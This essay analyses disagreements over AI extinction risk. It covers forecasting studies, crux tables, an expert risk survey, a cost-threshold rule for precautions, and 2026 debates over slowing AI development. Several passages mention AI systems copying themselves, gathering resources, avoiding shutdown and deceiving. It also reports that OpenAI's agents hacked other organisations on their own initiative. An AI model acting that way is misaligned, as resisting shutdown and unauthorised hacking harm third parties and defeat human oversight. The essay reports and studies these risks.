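The participants were 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people who were concerned about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, recommended many of the concerned group. An existential catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse in which the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. Participants argued on a private forum for eight weeks. Every fortnight, each of them also had a call with someone from the other side, in which they had to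 summarise that person's views and look for cruxes. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

The concerned group's median estimate fell from 25 to 20 percent, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. The discussions caused little of even this small change. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4.

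Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main reason the disagreement persisted. At the end of the study, Rosenberg and colleagues asked everyone for the best arguments on each side, and each group's account of the other's arguments largely matched that group's own. Listing arguments is a fairly easy test of understanding, though, and some participants still complained that the other side had missed their point. The sceptics had also all taken part in the 2022 tournament and still put the risk of extinction below 1 percent, so the study selected people whom argument had already failed to move. A mixed group of newcomers might have converged more.

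### The cruxes they found

Participants and staff suggested about 250 possible cruxes. Participants then made ten-minute forecasts on 33 of them and spent about an hour on each of four questions. Nearly all the questions had a deadline around 2030. The table gives each group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 if the event in the question happens and if it doesn't. The researchers took each median separately, so the figures in a row may not be consistent with one another.

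| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk if yes / if no | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: risk if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% | 1.0% / 0.10% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% / 32.4% | 3% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
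| The median superforecaster gives AI at least a 5 percent chance of causing extinction by 2100 | 30% | 28% / 16.7% | 5% | 1.0% / 0.02% |
| Major powers are at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% / 18.9% | 2% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
| AI solves one of several famous mathematical problems | 10% | 20% / 23.8% | 20% | 0.12% / 0.10% |
| The US economy grows by at least 4 percent a year on average | 25% | 25% / 25% | 10% | 0.10% / 0.10% |

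The most informative question for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The participants probably assumed that people they trust would have a good reason for becoming more or less worried, and didn't mean that they would simply follow their peers. This result isn't very helpful for guiding research, because it doesn't identify what that reason would be.

Apart from that, the two groups' best questions hardly overlapped. The concerned group's were about alignment. A theoretical solution that most careful people accept would reduce that group's median estimate to 2 percent, but it wouldn't change the median sceptic's. The sceptics' best questions were about harm in the real world, such as an AI system changing the result of an election by itself, or new technology capable of killing everyone. Much of the research that would reassure or alarm one side would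 therefore not change the other side's view.

The best shared crux was the one about METR. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate it with two participants, under the aliases Blake, a sceptic at 0.2 percent, and Yael, who was concerned and at 22.9 percent. If METR found the three abilities, Yael would rise to 30.5 percent and Blake only to 0.22, so the gap would grow from 22.7 to about 30 points. If it didn't, Yael would fall to 19.4 percent and the gap would shrink to about 19. Yael gave the finding a 31.5 percent chance and Blake 15 percent, which combine to about 22 percent. On the logarithmic measure, the expected disagreement falls by 5.35 percent. Rosenberg and colleagues convert this to a fall of 1.2 percentage points, but averaging the two gaps directly gives 1.0.

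Even that small convergence depends on whose forecast one uses. By Yael's own probabilities, the expected gap is 0.315 × 30.3 + 0.685 × 19.2, or 22.7 points, the same as before. The gap narrows only because the calculation includes Blake's lower probability that METR will find anything. So the study predicts that Yael will probably become less worried as 2030 approaches without the finding, and that Blake's view will hardly change.

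The same mechanism can push people apart. Riley, whose estimate is 30 percent, would raise it to 33.8 percent if the alignment researchers didn't halve theirs. Claire, whose estimate is one in a billion, would keep it there either way, and thought the researchers had only a 1 percent chance of changing their minds. Learning whether the researchers halved their estimates should increase the disagreement between Riley and Claire by about 10 percent.

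Individual pairs also varied a good deal around the medians. Rosenberg and colleagues compared all 121 pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant, and the METR question, in its short or long form, was the best convergent crux for 49 of them. For one pair, Flint and Riley, it is expected to close 23 percent of the disagreement. Two people who want to settle an argument would do better to find their own cruxes than to use the groups' cruxes.

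Some of the most common topics in public debate had no value of information for the median person in either group. These included whether the United States government would require testing before release, whether AI would divide the political parties, and whether growth would reach 4 percent. Explosive growth, of more than 15 percent in one year by 2070, mattered a lot to the concerned group, but the 22 participants disagreed about what it would mean. Ten would be more worried, because the AI behind such growth would be powerful. Eight would be less worried, because somebody must be controlling it. The other four wouldn't change their estimates.

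### Why no single crux closed much of the gap

Sceptics' low estimates limit how likely they can think a large change of mind is. Someone whose estimate is 0.1 percent can't consistently give themselves more than a 10 percent chance of ending up at 1 percent, because that chance alone accounts for their whole estimate. A sceptic who expected some event by 2030 to change their mind should already have a higher estimate. Several events together might still shift beliefs far more than one would, but the study didn't cover combinations.

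People may also have imagined different events when they read the same question. If the question is what they would think if an AI resisted being switched off, a worried person may picture it defying a powerful government, while a sceptic may picture a technicality in a laboratory test. The two might react the same way to a real event. The METR question has this weakness too, because an AI could avoid shutdown by renting computers from several companies or by breaking into well-guarded ones, and renting is much easier.

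There is also little evidence that people can predict how they will change their minds. In a ten-minute forecast, the median concerned participant estimated that two escalating AI disasters would raise the risk to 37 percent. When the group spent an hour on nearly the same question, the median was 17 percent, which was lower than where they had started. Many concerned participants also expected new AI policies to make little difference to their estimates, but soon afterwards political attention to AI led some of them to lower their estimates. The ranking of cruxes is therefore a rough guide, particularly below the top few, where the researchers found that much of the order could be due to chance.

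### Disagreements that outlast 2030

Most of the gap was about what happens later. Both groups expected that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95 percent of economically important mental work. The median sceptic gave this a 90 percent chance, slightly more than the concerned group's 88 percent. They disagreed about four other things:

- **How long AI will take to far surpass people at everything that matters.** The concerned group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045. The sceptics' was 2450, and three of them said it would never happen. They expected robotics to lag behind, and a long tail of important tasks to go on needing people.
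- **How often AI will acquire goals that could lead to human extinction.** The median chance that AI deliberately causes extinction by 2100 was 12 percent among the concerned and 0.02 percent among the sceptics.
- **Whether killing everyone will remain difficult.** Sceptics pointed to people in remote places. But this can't be the main disagreement, because the groups were still at 32 and 1 percent when Rosenberg and colleagues asked about AI killing 60 percent of humanity within five years.
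- **How well society will respond.** The sceptics expected people to notice the danger and act on it. They gave a 20 percent chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 without wide use, for instance because people had decided against it, while the concerned group gave 4 percent.

The groups' answers were much closer when the question covered a thousand years and a wider range of bad outcomes. These included extinction, the loss of half the population, and AI making life so bad that the median person rates their well-being below 4 out of 10.

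| When one of the bad outcomes happens | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next thousand years | 60% | 70% |

The last row implies a 40 percent chance of a bad outcome for the concerned group and 30 percent for the sceptics. Widening the definition of a bad outcome cut the ratio between the groups' estimates from more than 100 to less than 5, even with the deadline kept at 2100. That still left a gap of 27 percentage points, which fell to 10 only with the longer period. Sceptics in this study therefore often think AI could go badly wrong after everyone now alive has died. Several of them said that a 1 percent risk of extinction was already far too high.

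Forecasts for the year 3023 are nearly worthless as predictions, since most of the evidence on forecasting skill concerns events less than two years away, but they still help show what people believe.

These disagreements reflected deeper differences that had little to do with AI. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned group started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived. The sceptics thought many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while the concerned group thought many things would have to go right for it to survive. As with Carlsmith's chain, the choice of which chain of events to write down may have determined much of each person's estimate before they considered any evidence about AI.

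### Asking experts for better questions

Perhaps the collaboration missed the best cruxes. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a more systematic way of finding them. They interviewed 21 experts on AI or existential risk and three superforecasters. They first asked for the chance that AI would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100. They then asked for events, usually at three earlier dates such as 2030, 2050 and 2070, that were at least 10 percent likely and would change that estimate a lot.

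The researchers turned these answers into 75 forecasting questions, and eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was and how it would affect their view of the risk. The researchers then compared 13 of the questions with the ten most popular suitable questions about AI on two forecasting websites. Nine of the 13 were more informative than any of the ten. Among questions with a 2030 deadline, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the websites.

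The best question from the interviews was whether AI would cause large numbers of deaths by 2050 and the response would be ineffective. It was worth 6.3 percent of what an oracle could tell the superforecasters. The best of the popular questions, whether researchers would succeed in aligning superintelligent AI, was worth 0.28 percent. Another good question was whether, by 2030, AI systems would shut many people out of ordinary life in some country, for example by freezing the assets of 1 percent of the population for over a year or stopping 5 percent of adults from voting in a national election.

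The comparison is a little unfair to the websites, whose users pick questions because they are interesting, not because of what they imply about extinction. McCaslin and colleagues also offered interviewees $1,000 for producing one of the best questions. The ratings also come from eight people who were mostly sceptical about the risk. Still, the 21 experts who supplied the questions found events that sceptics considered informative, even though 13 of them put the risk above 10 percent. The method takes a lot of work, so it is probably worth using only where a decision depends on the result.

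As in the collaboration, superforecasters learned most from questions about actual harm, while experts also valued questions about alignment. Only 7 percent of the topics in the websites' questions concerned harm from AI, compared with 20 percent in the interviews. People who follow the popular questions will therefore hear a lot about how fast AI is improving but relatively little about the events that sceptics say would change their minds.

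### What has happened since

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate overall, and that both did much better than educated members of the public. But the typical forecaster in either group did not beat two simple rules, one predicting that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue.

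Both groups badly underestimated AI progress. Across three tests of language models and the International Mathematical Olympiad, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7 percent, and specialists 24.6 percent. The biggest surprise was the Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that a 2.3 percent chance and specialists 8.6 percent. Specialists did worse than superforecasters on climate technology, where both groups were too optimistic. Specialists predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters predicted $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50.

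The specialists were less wrong about AI, but they still gave what happened an average probability of only 24.6 percent. The institute also found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on these questions and their estimates of long-run risk. If someone predicted the Olympiad result correctly, that is some reason to trust their forecast of the next test of mathematical ability, but little reason to trust their estimate of extinction risk.

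Most of the questions from the 2023 collaboration are still open, but one appears to be settled. Participants had forecast whether AI would solve the Collatz conjecture, a Millennium Prize Problem or one of the unsolved problems on David Hilbert's 1900 list. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 seems to qualify, although under the study's rules a panel decides. The median sceptic had given such a solution a 20 percent chance, twice the median concerned participant's estimate.

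Both groups had said that such a solution would hardly affect their estimates of catastrophe, and the concerned group's median estimate was slightly lower if it happened. If they were right, the most famous advance of 2026 should have changed few minds about the risk. But they may have mispredicted their own reactions, since they spent only ten minutes on the question and probably pictured a single solution near 2030, not hundreds of solved problems by 2026. Asking the same 22 people again would be an easy way to test whether people change their minds as they say they will.

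Other cruxes are partly met or still undecided:

- **Developers shut down a power-seeking system.** The concerned group gave this a 30 percent chance and the sceptics 5 percent. The behaviours that count include hacking on the AI's own initiative, which OpenAI's agents did in 2026. But the developer also has to try to disable or destroy the system because of it, and discovering a breach in a later review isn't enough.
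- **METR finds the three dangerous abilities.** The 2026 break-ins don't meet this test either. An evaluator would have to conclude that AI can copy itself, gather resources and also avoid being switched off outside a controlled setting.
- **AI forecasts better than a team of superforecasters.** The concerned group gave this 33 percent and the sceptics 19 percent. In February 2026 the institute was still asking when AI would pass superforecasters on its benchmark. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* complains that the institute's summary lost the nuance of the full report, though the company has an obvious interest in the answer.
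- **Superforecasters become much more worried.** The institute will have to ask the tournament's superforecasters again in 2030. A survey that the Forecasting Research Institute published in June 2026 asked superforecasters about AI's overall impact and the timing of AGI. Their answers can't settle this crux, because someone can expect AGI soon without expecting it to kill anyone.

Fast progress in AI has weakened some of the sceptics' arguments, including the claim that AGI is much harder than experts think. It has not tested their claims that society will respond well or that AI is unlikely to acquire deadly goals. It also has not shown that the concerned group forecasts better, since the sceptics did better on the one question that seems to have an answer.

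Scoring the forecasts before 2030 would be unfair to the sceptics, because an event that happens can be counted immediately, while one that never happens can be counted only at the deadline. Early results therefore favour whoever gave higher probabilities, which the concerned group did on most questions. The tournament has its own questions that resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. In 2022, superforecasters gave that a 1 percent chance and specialists gave it 9 percent.

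## Which disagreements change what to do

Settling a crux can change someone's estimate of a risk without changing what they do about it. If Ana supports a safety law whenever she thinks the risk is above 1 percent, an argument that lowers her estimate from 12.8 to 7 percent won't change her vote. It therefore helps to rank risks separately by how severe they are, how much people disagree about them, and whether settling the disagreement would change a decision.

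### How 272 experts rank the risks

For the first ranking, Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025 (*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The MIT-led team used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The survey had three rounds, and 214 people completed all of them.

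The experts rated the 24 kinds of risk in the AI Risk Repository. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk was rated by between 34 and 163 people. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a worldwide collapse of democracy. They did this once assuming that nobody takes new precautions against AI risks, and again assuming that companies and governments make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts".

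| Risk | Average severity (1–5), no new precautions | Chance of catastrophe, no new precautions | Chance of catastrophe, pragmatic precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception and self-copying | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competition that leads developers to release unsafe systems | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
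| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

These are the five most severe risks, but their order means little because only 0.05 points separate the first from the fifth. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if no new precautions are taken. Those chances can't be added up because the categories overlap. A $100 billion loss is enough to count as a catastrophe, so the chances are much less alarming than a 10 percent chance of extinction would be.

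The experts may have been more worried than most of their colleagues, because some nominated themselves and all rated the subjects they had chosen to work on. When everyone could pick three top concerns from the whole list, the results differed somewhat from the severity ranking. For example, overreliance on AI came eighth among the concerns but twentieth by severity.

Ranking by disagreement gives another order. Saeri and colleagues found that the experts differed most about the chance of catastrophe, especially for risks with few precedents, such as misalignment and concentrated power. Cybercrime, by contrast, has a record on which people can base their estimates.

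Yet for most risks the experts agreed that the main responsibility for acting lies with governments and the companies that develop general-purpose AI. A minister can therefore decide whom to regulate before the experts agree about catastrophe. They were less sure what to expect of firms that supply computing power and data. That disagreement could change a liability law, but it is largely about values, so more evidence wouldn't settle it.

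### When a different estimate means a different choice

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* notes that most established risk management frameworks would treat a 10 percent chance of catastrophe in five years as intolerable. But a decision also depends on what a precaution costs and how well it works, and the survey covered neither.

Suppose a precaution costs *C* and removes a fraction *r* of a risk that has probability *p* and would cause a loss *L*. On average it prevents a loss of *p* × *r* × *L*, so it is worth taking when

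*p* > *C* / (*r* × *L*)

The table applies this rule to the final median estimates of existential risk from the 2023 collaboration, which were 0.12 percent for the sceptics and 20 percent for the concerned group. The costs in the table are invented.

| Cost, as a share of the loss | Share of the risk removed | Threshold | At 0.12 percent | At 20 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 10% | 0.01% | Act | Act |
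| 0.1% | 10% | 1% | Don't act | Act |
| 0.1% | 90% | 0.11% | Act | Act |
| 3% | 10% | 30% | Don't act | Don't act |

The two groups' estimates differ by a factor of more than 160, but the difference affects only one of these four choices. Both groups should want the precaution in the first row because its burden is so small, and the burden in the last row is too great for either. The third row shows that finding a more effective precaution can sometimes let two people agree on a plan without either changing their estimate of the danger.

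In the second row, wrongly failing to act is much worse than wrongly acting. Failing to act results in a net loss of 1.9 percent of *L* if the risk is really 20 percent, while acting wastes less than 0.09 percent of *L* if it is really 0.12 percent. An official should therefore act even if they give the concerned group only a 5 percent chance of being right. This reasoning is easy to abuse, because anyone can justify a precaution by imagining a large enough disaster. The case for acting depends on good evidence that the precaution would remove a tenth of the risk.

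The MIT survey gives some of the missing numbers, though not reliably. The experts' estimated chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities was about 10 percentage points lower with pragmatic precautions. If the catastrophe cost exactly $100 billion, that reduction would be worth up to $10 billion. But the experts may have imagined quite different precautions, and nobody told them what the precautions would cost.

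The rule leaves out several things, including risk aversion. It treats a 1 percent chance of losing $100 billion as equal to a certain loss of $1 billion, but most people would pay extra to avoid the risk of the larger loss, as they do when they insure a house. A risk-averse person should therefore act even below the threshold.

It also ignores whether people can undo their mistakes. A company can resume training after an unnecessary delay, but nobody can reverse an extinction. This favours temporary precautions. A permanent ban would be hard to reverse, so it needs a stronger case than a temporary pause does.

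Precautions can also create risks. Suppose the precaution in the second row adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of an equally bad disaster, perhaps by giving a government powers that a dictator could use. The threshold then doubles to 2 percent.

Finally, whoever pays for a precaution may not be the one it protects. If a company pays the whole cost but would suffer only a hundredth of the loss, its threshold is a hundred times as high. The precaution in the second row would then barely pay for itself even if disaster were certain. Saeri and colleagues see this problem in AI, where a developer that slows down to improve safety loses ground to competitors while everyone shares the benefit.

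### What opponents already agree on

If many disagreements don't affect decisions, people with very different expectations should be able to agree on some policies. Some well-known opponents tried to find such agreement in 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen had co-written *AI 2027*, and Narayanan and Kapoor had written *AI as Normal Technology*. At a two-day workshop in July, participants from both sides looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find hardly any.

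The AI researcher Nicholas Carlini then drafted a joint statement, which all five helped revise. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* lists 11 points of agreement, which the table groups by subject. "Strong AGI" here means AI that can do almost everything people can, just as well but faster and more cheaply.

| Subject | What both sides accept | What they still dispute |
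|---|---|---|
| The next few years | AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI, which probably won't arrive before 2029. Even then, AI may fail at simple errands such as booking a flight. | The *AI 2027* writers' median dates for strong AGI are 2030, 2033 and 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect it any time soon. |
| Test scores | AI may match or beat experts on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028. | Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. The others think some tests are good evidence that AI will soon automate AI research. |
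| Long-run importance | AI will matter at least as much as the internet, and strong AGI within a decade would not be normal. | Whether change will remain gradual |
| Alignment | Nobody has solved it, so people should treat every system as possibly misaligned. | Whether other controls would be enough for strong AGI |
| Critical systems | Current AI must not control nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions. | The *AI 2027* writers might allow some of this later, after rigorous proof of safety. |
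| Oversight | Developers should disclose their safety measures, independent auditors should test systems, and governments should build technical expertise. | No dispute stated |
| Use across the economy | It is generally good. | No dispute stated |
| Secret self-improvement | Rapid progress in secret would be dangerous, and governments should watch for it. | Whether a lack of real-world data would prevent rapid progress |

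Most of the policies impose a small burden compared with the harm they might prevent, like the precaution in the first row of the threshold table. They also have benefits that don't depend on strong AGI. For example, an auditor may discover biased programs as well as deceptive ones. Narayanan and Kapoor still say in their guide that it is hard to find a "middle ground" between the two views, but a government can require audits without finding one.

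The shared forecasts have been less reliable than the shared policies, and opponents who agree about the future may be making the same mistake. All five expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science by itself. That forecast already looks wrong, at least for mathematics, because OpenAI's agents solved a Millennium Prize Problem in September 2026.

People agree on goals more easily than on policies. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) proposes two requirements for realising AI's benefits: a society in which people keep meaningful control over their lives alongside AI, and enough stability between rival powers to build such a society. Hardly anyone would object to either, but someone who wants the United States to race ahead and someone who wants a treaty with China could both say they are pursuing stability.

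### The dispute over slowing down

The 11 points don't include a recommendation to slow AI down. Slowing down is much more expensive, and people have argued about it intensely since September 2026.

In a July report, Larsen and co-authors had already called for a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), they want the move to superintelligence to take perhaps a decade instead of one year. It was then disclosed that OpenAI's agents had hacked other organisations, and an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning about the danger to humanity.

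On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a plan for slowing AI development. According to *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026), leading companies would give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to giving this access. Amodei also wants democratic governments to help companies coordinate, and then to seek cooperation from authoritarian governments. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI also said development needs to slow down.

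**Danger.** Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) make the strongest version of the case for stopping in *The Problem*. They expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's. The case for a slowdown doesn't need so strong a premise. Larsen and co-authors also want a slowdown to give governments time to prepare for mass unemployment and to prevent a few companies or countries from gaining too much power.

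**Lives lost to delay.** The threshold rule can be applied to the earlier estimates of lives lost to a year's delay. If a year's slowdown removed a tenth of the risk of extinction, it would save lives on balance at any risk above about 0.14 percent on the lower estimate, or 7.5 percent on the higher one. The median sceptic in the 2023 collaboration puts the risk just below the lower threshold, and the median concerned participant puts it well above both. Settling which estimate is right would therefore change little for either of them, but it could decide whether someone who puts the risk at 2 or 5 percent would expect a slowdown to save lives.

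wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, thinks the cost could be far higher. On this view, AI is advancing quickly because of enormous investment, and a pause would scare investors away. Progress would then depend on the slow improvement of computer chips, and humanity might never build superintelligence at all, which wolajacy considers worse than a moderate existential risk. The argument about investors is plausible, but if chips keep improving, a collapse in investment seems more likely to cause a long delay than a permanent one.

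**Rivalry with China.** The White House doesn't want the United States to lose its lead, and Huamani and Chan list President Trump's opposition among the main obstacles to a slowdown. Supporters of a deal also take the rivalry seriously, which is why Larsen and co-authors ask for verification. The two sides therefore need to settle whether each country could detect the other's cheating soon enough to respond, not whether China is a rival. Better ways to monitor data centres might change some minds, though not Leopold Aschenbrenner's if he is right that a lead of a few months could be decisive.

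**Trust in companies.** In *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, Barrett (2026) calls the chief executives' warnings a "misdirection play" and the argument about China a "canard". Barrett complains that Altman and Amodei talk like passive witnesses to a danger that somebody else should prevent. In theory they could slow down their own companies at any time, though they would then lose ground to competitors.

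This kind of distrust matters more to how a slowdown should work than to whether there should be one. It is a reason to want inspectors with legal powers instead of visitors whose access depends on the company. In *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, MacCarthy and Beier (2026) propose something narrower than a general slowdown. They want policymakers to oversee the creation of scientific protocols for AI research, because the summer's cyberattacks happened before the models involved had been released to the public.

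Others trust governments less than companies. Weiss-Blatt (2026), in *The Power Grab of the AI Doomers*, objects that people worried about extinction have turned thought experiments into proposals for mass surveillance of researchers. The simple threshold rule omits this side effect. How serious it is depends on the proposal, since checking a few enormous data centres requires much less surveillance than monitoring every researcher's computer.

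| Position | Who holds it | Main question behind it | What might change their choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down together | Amodei, Altman, Musk, Larsen and co-authors | Danger | Evidence that nobody can verify an agreement |
| Stop until methods are much better | Bensinger and colleagues | Danger | A method of alignment that they trust |
| Stay ahead | The White House | Rivalry with China | A reliable way to check China's compliance |
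| Don't pause | wolajacy | Cost of delay | Evidence that investment would recover |
| Regulate research and testing | MacCarthy and Beier | Trust in companies | Evidence that companies can test dangerous models safely without new rules |
| Reject sweeping controls | Weiss-Blatt | Side effects | A plan that doesn't monitor individual researchers |

The last column is inferred from each side's argument, and people may not respond to such evidence as they should. Companies also have financial reasons for their positions. Anthropic and OpenAI have both been preparing to sell shares to the public, although OpenAI said it would not do so this year while it continues its safety work.

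### Whether one company should stop first

People who agree about the danger can still disagree about what to do. Scott Alexander supports a global pause but opposes campaigns that focus on "stop unilaterally and raise awareness" (SURA), a strategy in which a company would stop whether or not its competitors did. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, replies that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone should normally stop.

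Part of this dispute is about values. Mowshowitz calls building such a thing "deontologically evil", meaning wrong whatever the consequences. Someone who accepts that rule does not need the threshold calculation, because they would refuse to help even if refusing had no effect on the risk.

The remaining disagreement over a pause is about its effects. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, argues that leading companies can take burdensome precautions only while they are ahead, and that if they stopped, the others would catch up and everyone would take greater risks. Decker, whose post was sponsored by the AI company Mechanize, also sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within three years. If that is right, it is a reason to delay a pause, but not to rule one out later. The argument about leads also holds only if the leading companies would use their advantage to improve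 safety, so accepting it requires trusting them.

In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Geoffrey Irving (2026) defends a more limited plan. A company would announce that it had stopped training more advanced models, move staff to alignment and products, and resume training if the pause didn't persuade others to join. Irving also disputes that getting companies to promise to stop if others do must be easier than getting one to pause alone. To keep such a promise, a company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about its competitors, which companies rarely do.

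Whether a pause is worthwhile depends heavily on how competitors would react, as an invented example shows. Suppose one company's pause has a 10 percent chance of bringing in the others, which would reduce the risk by a tenth. It also has a 5 percent chance of putting a more reckless company in the lead, which would raise the risk by a fifth. On average these effects cancel out, so the pause isn't worth any sacrifice, however great the danger.

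If a promise to resume training halved the chance that a reckless company would take the lead, the pause would remove 0.5 percent of the risk on balance. If its other downsides equaled 0.001 percent of the loss, it would be worth trying at any risk above 0.2 percent. Alexander and Irving could therefore learn more from studying how companies respond to one another than from debating extinction again.

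### Katja Grace's disagreements with the people around her

Katja Grace, the lead author of a large survey of AI researchers, wants the public to understand the cost of letting AI development continue unchecked. On 10 November Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, listed points on which the people around her seemed to think differently. Three of them bear directly on a slowdown:

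- Stopping dangerous AI soon matters far more than avoiding too much regulation.
- If people stopped developing AI, they would be unlikely to go an extremely long time without restarting.
- Involving the public is not very dangerous.

The first point is about whether regulating AI too much is a smaller mistake than regulating it too little. Grace considers the stakes of overregulation minuscule in comparison, and adds that badly designed rules will often just slow AI down unintentionally. But bad rules can also do harm, for example by handing the lead to a less careful developer or giving officials too much power. Grace's claim is more convincing for temporary limits than for regulation in general.

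It also depends heavily on the second point, which is a forecast. Suppose that never building advanced AI would be half as bad as extinction, and that a pause would remove a tenth of the risk of extinction. Ignoring its other downsides, a pause with a 0.1 percent chance of becoming permanent would be worthwhile if the risk of extinction were above 0.5 percent. If the chance of permanence were 2 percent, the threshold would be 10 percent. Two people who both put the risk of extinction at 5 percent should therefore make opposite choices if one puts the chance of permanence at 0.1 percent and the other at 2 percent.

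Whether a pause would become permanent is therefore one of the most useful questions in the dispute, although the argument about danger gets more attention. Grace compares this worry to that of a person on fire who doesn't want the flames put out in case they can never get warm again. If AI is so beneficial, people will probably still want it after a pause. The comparison is a weaker reply to the fear that governments would keep powers they acquired during a pause. A law that ended the pause on a fixed date unless legislators renewed it would answer part of that concern.

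Grace's third point is a causal claim about politics. Some people fear that a roused public would behave unpredictably, but Grace does not. This disagreement matters for SURA because half of the strategy is to raise awareness. But the public may already be too involved for anyone to choose to keep it out. In September, Barrett attended a meeting with a member of Congress in suburban New Jersey where neighbours were asking about "recursively self-improving" machines.
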